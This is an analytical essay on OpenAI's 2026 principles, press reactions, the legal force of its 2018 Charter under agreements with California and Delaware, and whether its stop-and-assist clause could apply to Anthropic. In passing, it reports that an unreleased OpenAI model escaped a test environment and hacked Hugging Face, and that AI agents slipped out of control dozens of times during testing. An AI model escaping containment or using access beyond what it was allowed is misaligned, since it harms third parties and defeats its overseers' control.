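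Three days later *TIME* published *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), based on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. By then an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had paused a major training run. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) quotes Altman telling *TIME* that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published on 3 September, he went further, saying he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. This is close to the order he had proposed in June 2025.

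None of this was a retreat from the principles, which OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* presents as a guide to both its products and its policy work. OpenAI has also set up a Strategic Futures team. The team's overarching question, according to Ball (2026) in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, is how free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. Ball was writing in a personal capacity, but the team's existence suggests that OpenAI does not think access alone will protect people's freedom.

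### What the argument depends on

OpenAI has given the least support to the claim that power will end up either with a few companies or with people at large. Altman states it in the principles without arguing for it. In June he and Pachocki added governments and individuals to the list of those who might hold that power, and argued that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape". That is a reason to fear concentration, but it doesn't rule out outcomes in between. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out one such outcome, a range of competing AI providers.

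OpenAI relies mainly on history to support its claim that access gives people power. Altman and Pachocki describe electricity reaching rural American homes in the 1920s, where it replaced hours of hard work and later made possible things that nobody had planned. They credit it with part of the 23-year rise in average lifespans by the end of the century. In *Three Observations*, Altman preferred the example of the transistor, which spread into almost every product while few people thought about the companies making it. These are good examples of technology making nearly everyone better off, but weaker examples of it spreading power. Electric light made a family healthier and richer without giving it any more say over the electric company.

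According to the June agenda, OpenAI also has as many women as men among its users, and more users earning under $100,000 than over it. These figures are evidence of wide reach, but they don't measure how much those people can do with the tools.

The evidence on cost is much better. Altman estimated in *Three Observations* that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The price per token, the small unit of text by which developers pay for AI, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But he also wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each further step up requires several times as much as the one before. Together, these observations mean that today's best AI soon becomes cheap, while the next advance remains very expensive. OpenAI's answer is to build far more infrastructure.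 In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of it every week.

Society also has to adapt in time. Altman wrote in 2025 that it is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", and cited how people found new work after the industrial revolution as a precedent. He and Pachocki compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests. OpenAI can also draw on its own experience of iterative deployment. In the Senra interview, Altman added a newer reason for optimism. Businesses had taken up AI much more slowly than he expected after GPT-4, which should make the transition "smoother and slower". Slow adoption by businesses is reassuring about jobs but less so about cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, because attackers don't need a company's approval to use AI.

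Finally, the AI has to do what its users want. If it pursued its own aims, giving it to everyone would spread the AI's power rather than the users'. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". Its main answer is to have AI systems help with alignment research, which Altman and Pachocki consider necessary for enough progress. Even if they are right that people can't make enough progress alone, people and AI together might not make it in time.

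## How the press and experts read the principles

Most of the public reaction to Altman's post came from journalists. The news aggregator Ground News lists six articles, all from the press, on its page for Desmarais's Euronews article, and credits Business Insider with breaking the story on Monday 27 April. Former OpenAI staff, nonprofit-law scholars and AI safety researchers have written a great deal about the company, but few seem to have responded to this post, and just as few people seem to have defended it outright.

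The timing may explain some of this, because Musk's case opened the same week. Bloomberg Law's *Musk and Altman Head to Trial in Feud Over Future of OpenAI* (2026) said the trial could determine the company's future. Digital Watch's *Mission, money, and the future of OpenAI* (2026), a policy newsletter for 24 to 30 April, led with the trial and did not mention the principles. It also noted that courts might start treating an AI lab's public-spirited promises as legally binding.

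### A retreat from AGI and from firm promises

Business Insider's article, which index.vn (2026) reposted, shaped much of the coverage. It lists three differences between the Charter and the principles: less emphasis on AGI, a reversal on competition with other labs, and vaguer commitments. Desmarais and the blogger caput (2026), in *Their principles*, made nearly the same three points in the same order. Some of these writers may have read the others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent readings would be.

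On AGI, caput made the best case that the change in wording matters. AGI was the reason for OpenAI's nonprofit structure, its pitch to recruits and Musk's donations, so a statement of principles that barely mentions it looks like a change of purpose. But Altman kept AGI in the mission, and putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible is hardly a smaller ambition. OpenAI had also planned in 2018 to pay attention to the AI of the day, writing in the Charter that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI" and would try to lead in the areas that fitted its mission. Desmarais goes too far in writing that OpenAI is less concerned with AGI than it used to be, since Altman and Pachocki set a goal in June of "a personal AGI" for everyone.

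Business Insider called the change on competition a "180-degree shift". Its best evidence is that the principles omit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, in which, in caput's words, OpenAI had "promised to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". But the clause applied only to a careful rival close to AGI, and OpenAI never promised to avoid competition in general. Business Insider also left out Altman's sentence about collaborating with "other AGI efforts" before going further, which Desmarais did report. That promise is weak, but a company that had turned completely against cooperation would have had no reason to make it.

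Business Insider then drew the much bolder conclusion that OpenAI would if necessary put being competitive ahead of AI for everyone. In support, it quotes the passage where Altman can imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience". But if OpenAI withheld a model's help with virology because terrorists might use it to make a pathogen, it would be giving up some empowerment for resilience, and it would probably lose some customers to less careful rivals. So the passage is, if anything, evidence against Business Insider's conclusion. OpenAI might cite safety as an excuse for holding back a product for commercial reasons, but evidence of that would have to come from the company's conduct, because Altman didn't write that.

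Other outlets repeated the mistake anyway. Business Insider had called the message implicit, but Ground News's summary of the coverage presented it as an explicit statement in the revised text that OpenAI "may prioritize competitiveness". In South Korea, Digital Today repeated Business Insider's account of a shift from AGI toward competitiveness and infrastructure.

According to index.vn's copy of the article, investors that week were valuing Anthropic at around $1 trillion and OpenAI at around $850 billion on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their stakes privately. This gave OpenAI a motive to compete harder, but it doesn't change the meaning of the passage.

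The third complaint, that the principles are vague, is partly right because Altman dropped or weakened several commitments, but the critics' argument about verbs is weak. Business Insider and caput both associate the Charter with "we commit", "we will" and "we expect", and caput thinks the principles' verbs, such as "we believe", belong in a press release. But Altman writes "we will" six times in the principles, compared with three times in the shorter Charter.

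Business Insider also said that OpenAI had moved from making its own promises to making suggestions for everyone else. That is fair for new economic models, which Altman leaves to governments, but not for infrastructure. Altman writes that "we need to build" it, then discusses OpenAI's own spending. Desmarais misreads the same sentence as asking governments to develop the technology that will make infrastructure cheaper.

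### Business and politics

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* presents the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. This reading is the easiest to confirm, because Altman openly defends the company's heavy spending as a way to universal prosperity. He had made much the same case in 2025, so he didn't invent it for the principles. But even a sincere belief can be convenient for OpenAI, because if the principles require enormous amounts of compute, almost anything the company does to grow counts as serving them.

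The Decoder's more interesting point is that OpenAI can stay a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralization. Altman's two futures leave out competition between providers. If nine in ten people relied on ChatGPT for their work, they would all have access to AI, which is what Altman asks for, but a single update from OpenAI could change what all of them were able to do. OpenAI partly filled this gap on 30 November, when it wrote that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Anyone who accepts that should want OpenAI to have strong rivals, a conclusion that is hard to draw from the April post.

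The Decoder also suspected that Altman was answering critics of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In February, according to Desmarais, Anthropic had refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI signed its own deal on 28 February, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. The Decoder read the call for democratic decisions as an indirect criticism of Anthropic for setting its own limits. This is a plausible guess, since someone who thinks elected governments should make the key decisions may well object when a lab restricts military use of its AI. But Altman names neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon, and OpenAI had wanted shared governance of AGI since at least 2023.

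*OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, describes a company that is moving beyond technology and wants a say in the rules for the AI that people already use. OpenAI had mostly discussed the long-term risks of AGI in 2018, but by 2026 Altman was writing about who benefits from automation and what states should do about it, questions that the boycott campaign QuitGPT was also raising. Heise's reading held up well, as OpenAI wrote in its June policy agenda that the principles shape "how we engage in public policy".

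heise is on weaker ground about motives. It suggests that the commitment against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure and looming regulation, but it also notes that Altman had called for international regulation before. He may have believed in it all along, or he may have found it useful to keep saying so, and the text fits both. heise also credits Altman with a concession he didn't make, that huge data centers might at first seem to contradict a decentralized future. Altman conceded only that the spending looks weird. The contradiction is heise's own observation, and a good one, since very few companies can afford to build on that scale.

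### Too flexible to be principles, or specific enough to test

Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, finished OpenAI's post unsure what its principles were. In *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*, he argues that principles should be "clear and emphatic", and that OpenAI's are soft enough to give the company more room to maneuver than it had before. He also finds them contradictory, because getting AI to everyone means releasing products quickly and reaching more users, while safety calls for restraint.

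Altman would probably answer that iterative deployment reconciles the two. Learning from each release works for harms that start small and that OpenAI can notice and correct. It is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, where one bad release might be enough to cause serious harm. Altman says OpenAI will be cautious while it is uncertain, so the principles allow for a delay, but they give readers little idea of when to expect one.

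Barlow's other argument is weaker. He compares the post with Altman's writing from eleven months earlier, which declared that "the takeoff has started", and concludes from the softer tone that AGI must be further away than it had sounded. A company's tone is a bad guide to the state of its research, and Altman had other reasons to sound calmer in April 2026. A trial was about to start, and his house had been attacked two weeks earlier.

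In *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, written for eWeek, Harvey (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Barlow. He thought the post's existence was the most useful thing about it, because regulators and users now had something concrete to measure OpenAI against. He then measured OpenAI against the principles using three recent stories. OpenAI passed the first test, on formal safety systems, with its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to track whether its models pose serious risks. Harvey called the framework detailed and serious work.

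Harvey's second test was whether the company's culture matched the principles. He drew on a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who used internal memos and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Sutskever had compiled 70 pages of Slack messages alleging that Altman misled the board about safety protocols. OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but dissolved the team after reportedly giving it far less. When the reporters asked to speak to someone working on existential safety, an OpenAI spokesperson said he wasn't familiar with the term. Harvey's third test was accountability to outsiders. He cited OpenAI's failure to alert the police about a user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

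All three stories predate the post, so they can't show that OpenAI broke the principles, but they do give a reason to doubt that it will keep them. Harvey also reads a little too much into the text when he takes it as a claim that OpenAI should answer to the public. Altman invites "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but he doesn't offer anyone outside the company the power to act on what they find.

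Barlow and Harvey are each right about different sentences in the principles. Outsiders can check Altman's promise to be open about changes, because OpenAI would break it by quietly dropping a principle. They can also check what the Foundation spends on resilience. But nobody could say in advance what would count as breaking a promise to want "a future where everyone can have an excellent life".

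*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published a year after OpenAI's deal with the attorneys general, instead grades the company on its duties under the law and the agreement with California. The graders found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because almost all the directors sat on both boards. The advantage of this standard is that another party has the right to enforce the agreement.

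### From nonprofit lab to commercial company

Many of these criticisms fit a familiar story in which OpenAI started as a nonprofit lab that promised to put humanity first, became a commercial company, and has now written principles to match. caput tells this story almost sympathetically, saying that companies grow up and later reread "with embarrassment" the promises they made when they were small and broke. It finds nothing scandalous in the new text and gives OpenAI some credit for not pretending that its principles are permanent.

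People with more expertise had made a harsher version of the argument before the post. Fortune reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to comment on Musk's lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request, and they accused OpenAI in their brief of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Several of them, including Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, also signed Not For Private Gain's open letter. Ebrahim had also objected to the restructuring before the post. All of them were criticizing OpenAI's legal structure and conduct rather than the principles, though the principles gave them little reason to change their minds.

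The best textual evidence for the story is that Altman left out the fiduciary duty and the promise about conflicts of interest, the two clauses most awkward for a company with shareholders. However, Altman doesn't discuss OpenAI's legal form, and the restructuring came six months before the post, so the post only shows how the company thinks after the change.

The strongest reply on OpenAI's behalf is that a company with hundreds of millions of users needs rules for the products those people use now. The Charter doesn't help decide whether ChatGPT should write a realistic murder for a novelist, and nobody in 2018 had any reason to expect it to. OpenAI also kept the Charter, although BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* said the new framework replaces it, and caput wrote that the stop-and-assist clause was gone. In June 2026 the Charter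 was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, and OpenAI still introduced it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

This reply refutes the claim that OpenAI replaced the Charter, but it explains the omissions less well. OpenAI could have written rules for its products and still repeated its promise about conflicts of interest in one more sentence. It also already had product rules in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls that "potentially OpenAI's most important document", and a novelist would learn more from it than from Altman's phrase "very broad latitude". So the need for product rules can't be the main reason for the principles, which are closer to a public account of what OpenAI thinks its purpose is.

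### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, such as how emphatic a principle ought to be. The rest depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Does the Charter still bind OpenAI? BeInCrypto assumed that it doesn't, while the best defense of the company assumes that it still counts for something.
- Would OpenAI still stand aside for a careful rival, and has it worked with other labs on safety since April? Business Insider and caput thought it had given up on the first.
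- When nearly everyone uses AI from a few providers, how much power do the users gain, and how much do the providers? The Decoder's objection turns on this.
- Do democratic processes settle any of the key decisions about AI, and how much do AI companies spend on influencing them?
- When OpenAI restricts its users, is it reducing a danger or protecting its business? Business Insider's inference needs the second answer.
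- Has OpenAI's spending on infrastructure made AI cheaper, and who has shared in the gains?
- Have OpenAI and its Foundation paid for the defenses that Altman described, and has the company held back when safety required it?
- Has OpenAI announced and explained its changes of course? If it has, Harvey's standard is worth something, and if it hasn't, Barlow was right to be suspicious of all that flexibility.

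## Does the Charter still bind OpenAI?

The Charter still binds OpenAI, but loosely. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with two states to keep publishing the Charter and to follow its principles in carrying out the company's mission. Publishing a newer statement doesn't release OpenAI from that agreement. However, the commitment is short and general, and hardly anyone has the right to enforce it.

The Charter had more legal force before the restructuring. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, points out that the old for-profit company's operating agreement required it to put the Charter's principles ahead of profit in everything it did. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they could enforce that rule themselves.

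The restructuring replaced the old company with a new one. The new company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets a company's purpose and its directors' powers, contains the mission but not the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) made its agreement with OpenAI in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. In the fourth paragraph, OpenAI promises that the new public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, will publish the Charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

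Read strictly, this is only a promise to publish. The words about using the principles describe the Charter, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that they create no duty. That argument is harder to make in Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured, including one that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

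The formal Delaware document is a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued the same day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites the third paragraph of that document and the fourth paragraph of California's, and concludes that both states required the company to adopt the Charter as its working principles. It also quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office, who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". That description suggests the company has to do more than keep the Charter online.

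OpenAI can't end the California memorandum on its own, because that takes the written consent of both sides. The memorandum is between California and OpenAI's nonprofit, now the Foundation, rather than the company. So if the company took the Charter down, California would probably have to pursue the Foundation, which appoints the company's board.

The mission has much better protection than the Charter. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, and the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it approves. Neither rule mentions the OpenAI Charter. The notice rule refers to "the PBC Delaware charter", but this means the certificate of incorporation.

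### Whether OpenAI may edit the Charter

The California memorandum identifies the Charter only by its title and web address, with no date and no copy of the text. If OpenAI deleted the stop-and-assist clause from its website, it would still be publishing a document called the OpenAI Charter at that address, so it is unclear whether the deletion would break OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI could point out that the memorandum is stricter elsewhere. One paragraph keeps the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified", and another requires the nonprofit to notify California before it materially changes the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The memorandum could have frozen the Charter's text or required notice of changes to it in the same way, but it does neither.

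California would answer that nobody bargains for a promise to publish whatever OpenAI likes, because such a promise is worthless. It could add that the attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him, including a description of the Charter as it then stood, when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. I expect a court would accept small corrections but be much less willing to accept the removal of a whole commitment.

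### What the promise could require

A court could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back online, but it would be harder to order the company to use the principles. How much harder depends on the clause.

The duty to humanity has survived best, even though Altman left it out of the 2026 principles. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe legal duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general as their representative. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else they can balance the two. Not For Private Gain criticizes this arrangement for letting directors consider profit in decisions about lobbying, for example.

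The promise to minimize conflicts of interest is vaguer, but some of OpenAI's dealings already seem at odds with it. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it needed the chips and that minimizing conflicts doesn't mean having none. California would have an easier case under another paragraph of the memorandum, which requires robust conflict-of-interest policies.

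The stop-and-assist clause would be the hardest to enforce directly. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" that don't exist yet, so a judge couldn't easily order the company to carry out the clause.

The Charter could also bind OpenAI less directly, through the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The clause on standing aside for a rival comes under the Charter's heading on long-term safety, and OpenAI's stated reason for it was that a race could leave no time for precautions. If standing aside is a safety issue, the company's directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders, and the Charter would be good evidence of what the mission required of them. The directors could avoid this by treating competition as a business matter. The memorandum says that safety issues include the Safety and Security Committee's decisions, but it doesn't define their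 limits.

Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's renewed commitment to stop-and-assist was an important win for the states. But the group also wrote that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. That is right about the directors' duties under corporate law, but OpenAI still has to keep its promises to the states.

The group asked OpenAI to disclose immediately any information about how it would apply the clause. A useful answer would include who decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and what help OpenAI would give. Without those details, outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had ignored the clause, and its directors would have to work out how to apply it when a rival was already close.

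### Who can enforce it

| Who | What they can do | Use for the Charter |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Sue over the memorandum in San Francisco; supervise the Foundation as a charity | Direct for publication, arguable for use |
| Delaware's attorney general | Hold OpenAI to its commitments; represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Direct, since use of the principles is a listed commitment |
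| The Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Could replace directors who ignored the Charter |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safety measures and halt releases | Could apply the safety clauses |
| Shareholders with at least 2% | Sue if directors fail to weigh the public benefit | Indirect, through the mission |

The table omits users, rival labs and the general public because the agreements give them no role in enforcement. They can, however, lobby the people who have one. In a letter publicized by the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review whether OpenAI's governance and its compliance with the memorandum gave enough protection against conflicts of interest.

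On paper, the Foundation's board could do the most from day to day, but by the autumn of 2026 nine of its 11 members also sat on the company's board, which it would have to discipline. The two exceptions were Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September, in time to meet the one-year deadline for a second director outside the company's board. In 2025 experts warned, in an article carried by LAist, that the for-profit company could end up in control in many ways.

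The Foundation also has a financial reason not to let OpenAI stand aside for a rival. Its warrant gives it extra shares only if the share price rises steeply, and it would probably not get them if OpenAI stood aside. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed where the public would benefit from caution.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most specific powers. It oversees safety in the development and release of models, and a contract between the Foundation and the company gives it what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require fixes or stop a release without proving that the company broke a rule, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It could hold back one dangerous model after another, but nothing in the memorandum clearly lets it order OpenAI to help a competitor.

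Some of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board document, which was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain asked for it. The group also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* wrongly treats proper staffing as a requirement of the memorandum. The company must provide staff and resources free of charge, but only if the Foundation reasonably requests them, and the Foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree.

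Shareholders are the least likely to defend the Charter. The 2% stake needed to sue over the mission was worth about $10 billion at the restructuring, and investors with that much at stake seldom sue a company for putting profit first. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that, as of mid-2025, no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission. Shareholders could also work against the Charter by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. But if the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares.

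That leaves the attorneys general, who have shown that they will act. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the company's models hacked Hugging Face. Two weeks later California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation.

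California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's opening paragraphs mention neither the Charter nor the memorandum. The state probably chose these laws for practical reasons. It can seek civil penalties for unfair competition, while the memorandum sets no penalties, and a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled people without first deciding what it means to use a principle. But the choice also suggests that the Charter isn't the first thing a state would rely on, even in a case about safety.

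### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, because a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The jury deliberated for two hours, AP reported, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May 2026.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI stuck to its mission, or support Musk's claim that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman "did it". The jury also didn't rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's donations, about $38 million, came without conditions.

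Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances look poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said findings of this kind can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the deadline is usually a clear rule. Even if Musk won the appeal, it might only reopen the dispute over whether he sued in time.

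The verdict doesn't weaken the position of California and Delaware. Musk sued over how OpenAI had treated a donor and its original purpose, whereas the states' position rests on promises OpenAI made to them in October 2025. If OpenAI breaks one of those promises, Musk's missed deadline won't be a defense.

### Two sets of principles and one annual report

OpenAI has presented both the Charter and the five newer principles as guides to its work, but it doesn't seem to have explained which takes priority if they conflict.

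The 2026 principles usually don't conflict with the Charter, and nothing in the California memorandum stops OpenAI from adopting more principles. Adaptability is the difficult one, because Altman reserves the right to change OpenAI's operating principles as the company learns, but OpenAI promised the Charter's principles to two states. If OpenAI ever had to choose, it would have a stronger legal obligation to follow the Charter, since it made no comparable agreement about the 2026 principles.

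The annual report is the obvious place for OpenAI to clarify the Charter's status. The memorandum requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. Delaware doesn't ordinarily require this of public benefit corporations, so the public wouldn't have had these reports if the states hadn't secured them. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but it was a year old by late October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one.

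The memorandum also doesn't require the report to mention the Charter. OpenAI could measure its progress by the number of people using ChatGPT and the falling price of AI, which would fit the 2026 principles well. To measure its progress against the Charter, it would also have to report on its conflicts of interest, its safety research and its readiness to help a rival.

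## The promise to stop competing and help a rival

When OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause in 2018, it had no particular rival in mind. By 2026, Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Founded by former senior OpenAI staff, it warned about the dangers of AI at least as loudly as OpenAI did, and it seems to have been ahead for part of the year.

The clause applies to a rival that is value-aligned, safety-conscious, ahead of OpenAI and close to AGI, which typically means a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI named no judge for any of these conditions, so by default its own managers and directors would decide whether to give up their business. It could have chosen more neutral judges:

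| Condition | A plausible judge | A plausible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Value-aligned | Directors with no financial stake in either company | The project's legal purpose, and whether it gives up revenue to keep to it |
| Safety-conscious | Outside evaluators with access to its models and safety records | Whether it has delayed or restricted models because they were dangerous |
| Close to AGI | A panel of independent forecasters | The odds that within two years it will have systems that outperform people at most paid work |
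| Ahead of OpenAI | A testing body that both companies trust | The same tests on each company's best unreleased models |

### Is Anthropic careful enough?

"Value-aligned" is the vaguest condition, since OpenAI didn't specify whose values it meant. It most naturally means that the project should want AGI to benefit everyone. Anthropic's values came under pressure in February 2026, when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic said officials had threatened to remove it from their systems and to force it to drop its safeguards, Asianet Newsable reported. The same week, according to Fortune (2026), Altman backed Anthropic's demand for explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that strike without human oversight.

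So OpenAI's chief executive thought Anthropic had taken the right position on a very hard question, even though doing so hurt Anthropic. Yet OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal. The deal didn't break the clause, which applies only if the rival is also close to AGI, but it suggests that OpenAI wasn't thinking of standing aside.

But earlier that month, Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials about ads in ChatGPT "deceptive", PPC Land reported. A dispute over commercials has little bearing on how a company would handle AGI. Competitors can always find something to object to, though, which is a good reason not to let OpenAI be the only judge of a rival's values.

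A more serious objection is that Anthropic is racing too. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argued that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic had led to something like a race to build ever more powerful models. Anthropic bears some of the responsibility for that.

Anthropic fairly easily qualifies as a safety-conscious company in the ordinary sense of the words. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, so that researchers could understand the threats better. Anthropic would fail a stricter standard that required a safety-conscious company to refuse to race. But OpenAI would have trouble insisting on that standard, because it promised to help careful projects, even imperfect ones, and its realistic alternative to helping Anthropic is racing it.

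### Was it close to AGI, and ahead?

By the spring of 2026, one could argue that the clause already applied because Anthropic was careful and in the lead, and AGI was probably less than two years away.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic was ahead. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, the *Financial Times* described OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. Investors had also valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI in April, but they based this on expected profits, which are a poor guide to who is closest to AGI.

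OpenAI said that Astra outperformed both Claude and Google's Gemini. Astra also matched human performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that OpenAI did not run itself. So if Anthropic was ahead in the spring, it had probably lost its lead by the autumn. OpenAI never specified how long a rival would have to stay ahead, which matters when the lead can change within months.

Whether AGI was close is harder to judge. The day before Astra's release, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." If he meant that Astra was AGI, then OpenAI had got there first and the clause could never apply to anyone. But AGI would then have been only months away in the spring, so a leading lab would easily have met the two-year condition at that time. He probably meant something looser, since matching people on one benchmark is much less than outperforming them at most paid work.

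Another clue is OpenAI's own target date for a fully autonomous AI researcher, March 2028, which was a little under two years away in late April 2026. If OpenAI thought the target was realistic, it should have taken seriously the possibility that a lab ahead of it would reach AGI in the same period. But companies often miss their targets, and a system that can do AI research might still be unable to do most other paid work.

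Even a reliable forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle whether the clause applies, because the clause concerns a single project. Suppose three labs are equally far along, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If "success" means building it first, each lab has a chance of about 27%, and none meets the condition. If it means building it at all, each might have a 70% chance, because a lab a few months behind the winner will usually succeed too, and all three would meet the condition at once. The clause is least clear in a close race, when OpenAI would need it most, because its wording allows both readings.

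The spring argument was therefore reasonable about who was careful and who was ahead, but there was much less evidence about the odds. By September OpenAI no longer considered itself behind, and if it was right, the clause didn't apply regardless of the odds.

### What OpenAI's leaders have said

OpenAI's leaders have spoken more about the idea behind the clause than about the clause itself. Brockman began his remark about OpenAI's goal by saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," which Not For Private Gain quotes in its open letter. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether Anthropic has ever met the clause's conditions.

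At Musk's trial, Brockman answered questions under oath about OpenAI's original charter and its stated mission, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but the stop-and-assist clause does not appear to have come up in the testimony that news outlets reported. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused OpenAI of failing to share its technology or prioritize safety as its "founding charter" required, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. He probably meant OpenAI's 2015 founding documents, because in the 2018 Charter OpenAI already said it expected to publish less.

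The trial came closest to discussing the clause when the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified. He told jurors that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Such an advantage gives every lab a reason to race, which was OpenAI's stated worry in 2018. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that Musk's lawyers still had to connect Russell's concerns to specific decisions or documents. The stop-and-assist clause addresses this danger in writing, so it could have helped them. It would have been an awkward argument for Musk, though, because he runs a competing AI company.

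Brockman also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. He would presumably lose much of that if OpenAI stood aside for Anthropic. A fair procedure would therefore not let him decide whether it should, though his stake doesn't prove that he would judge a rival unfairly.

### Smaller kinds of help

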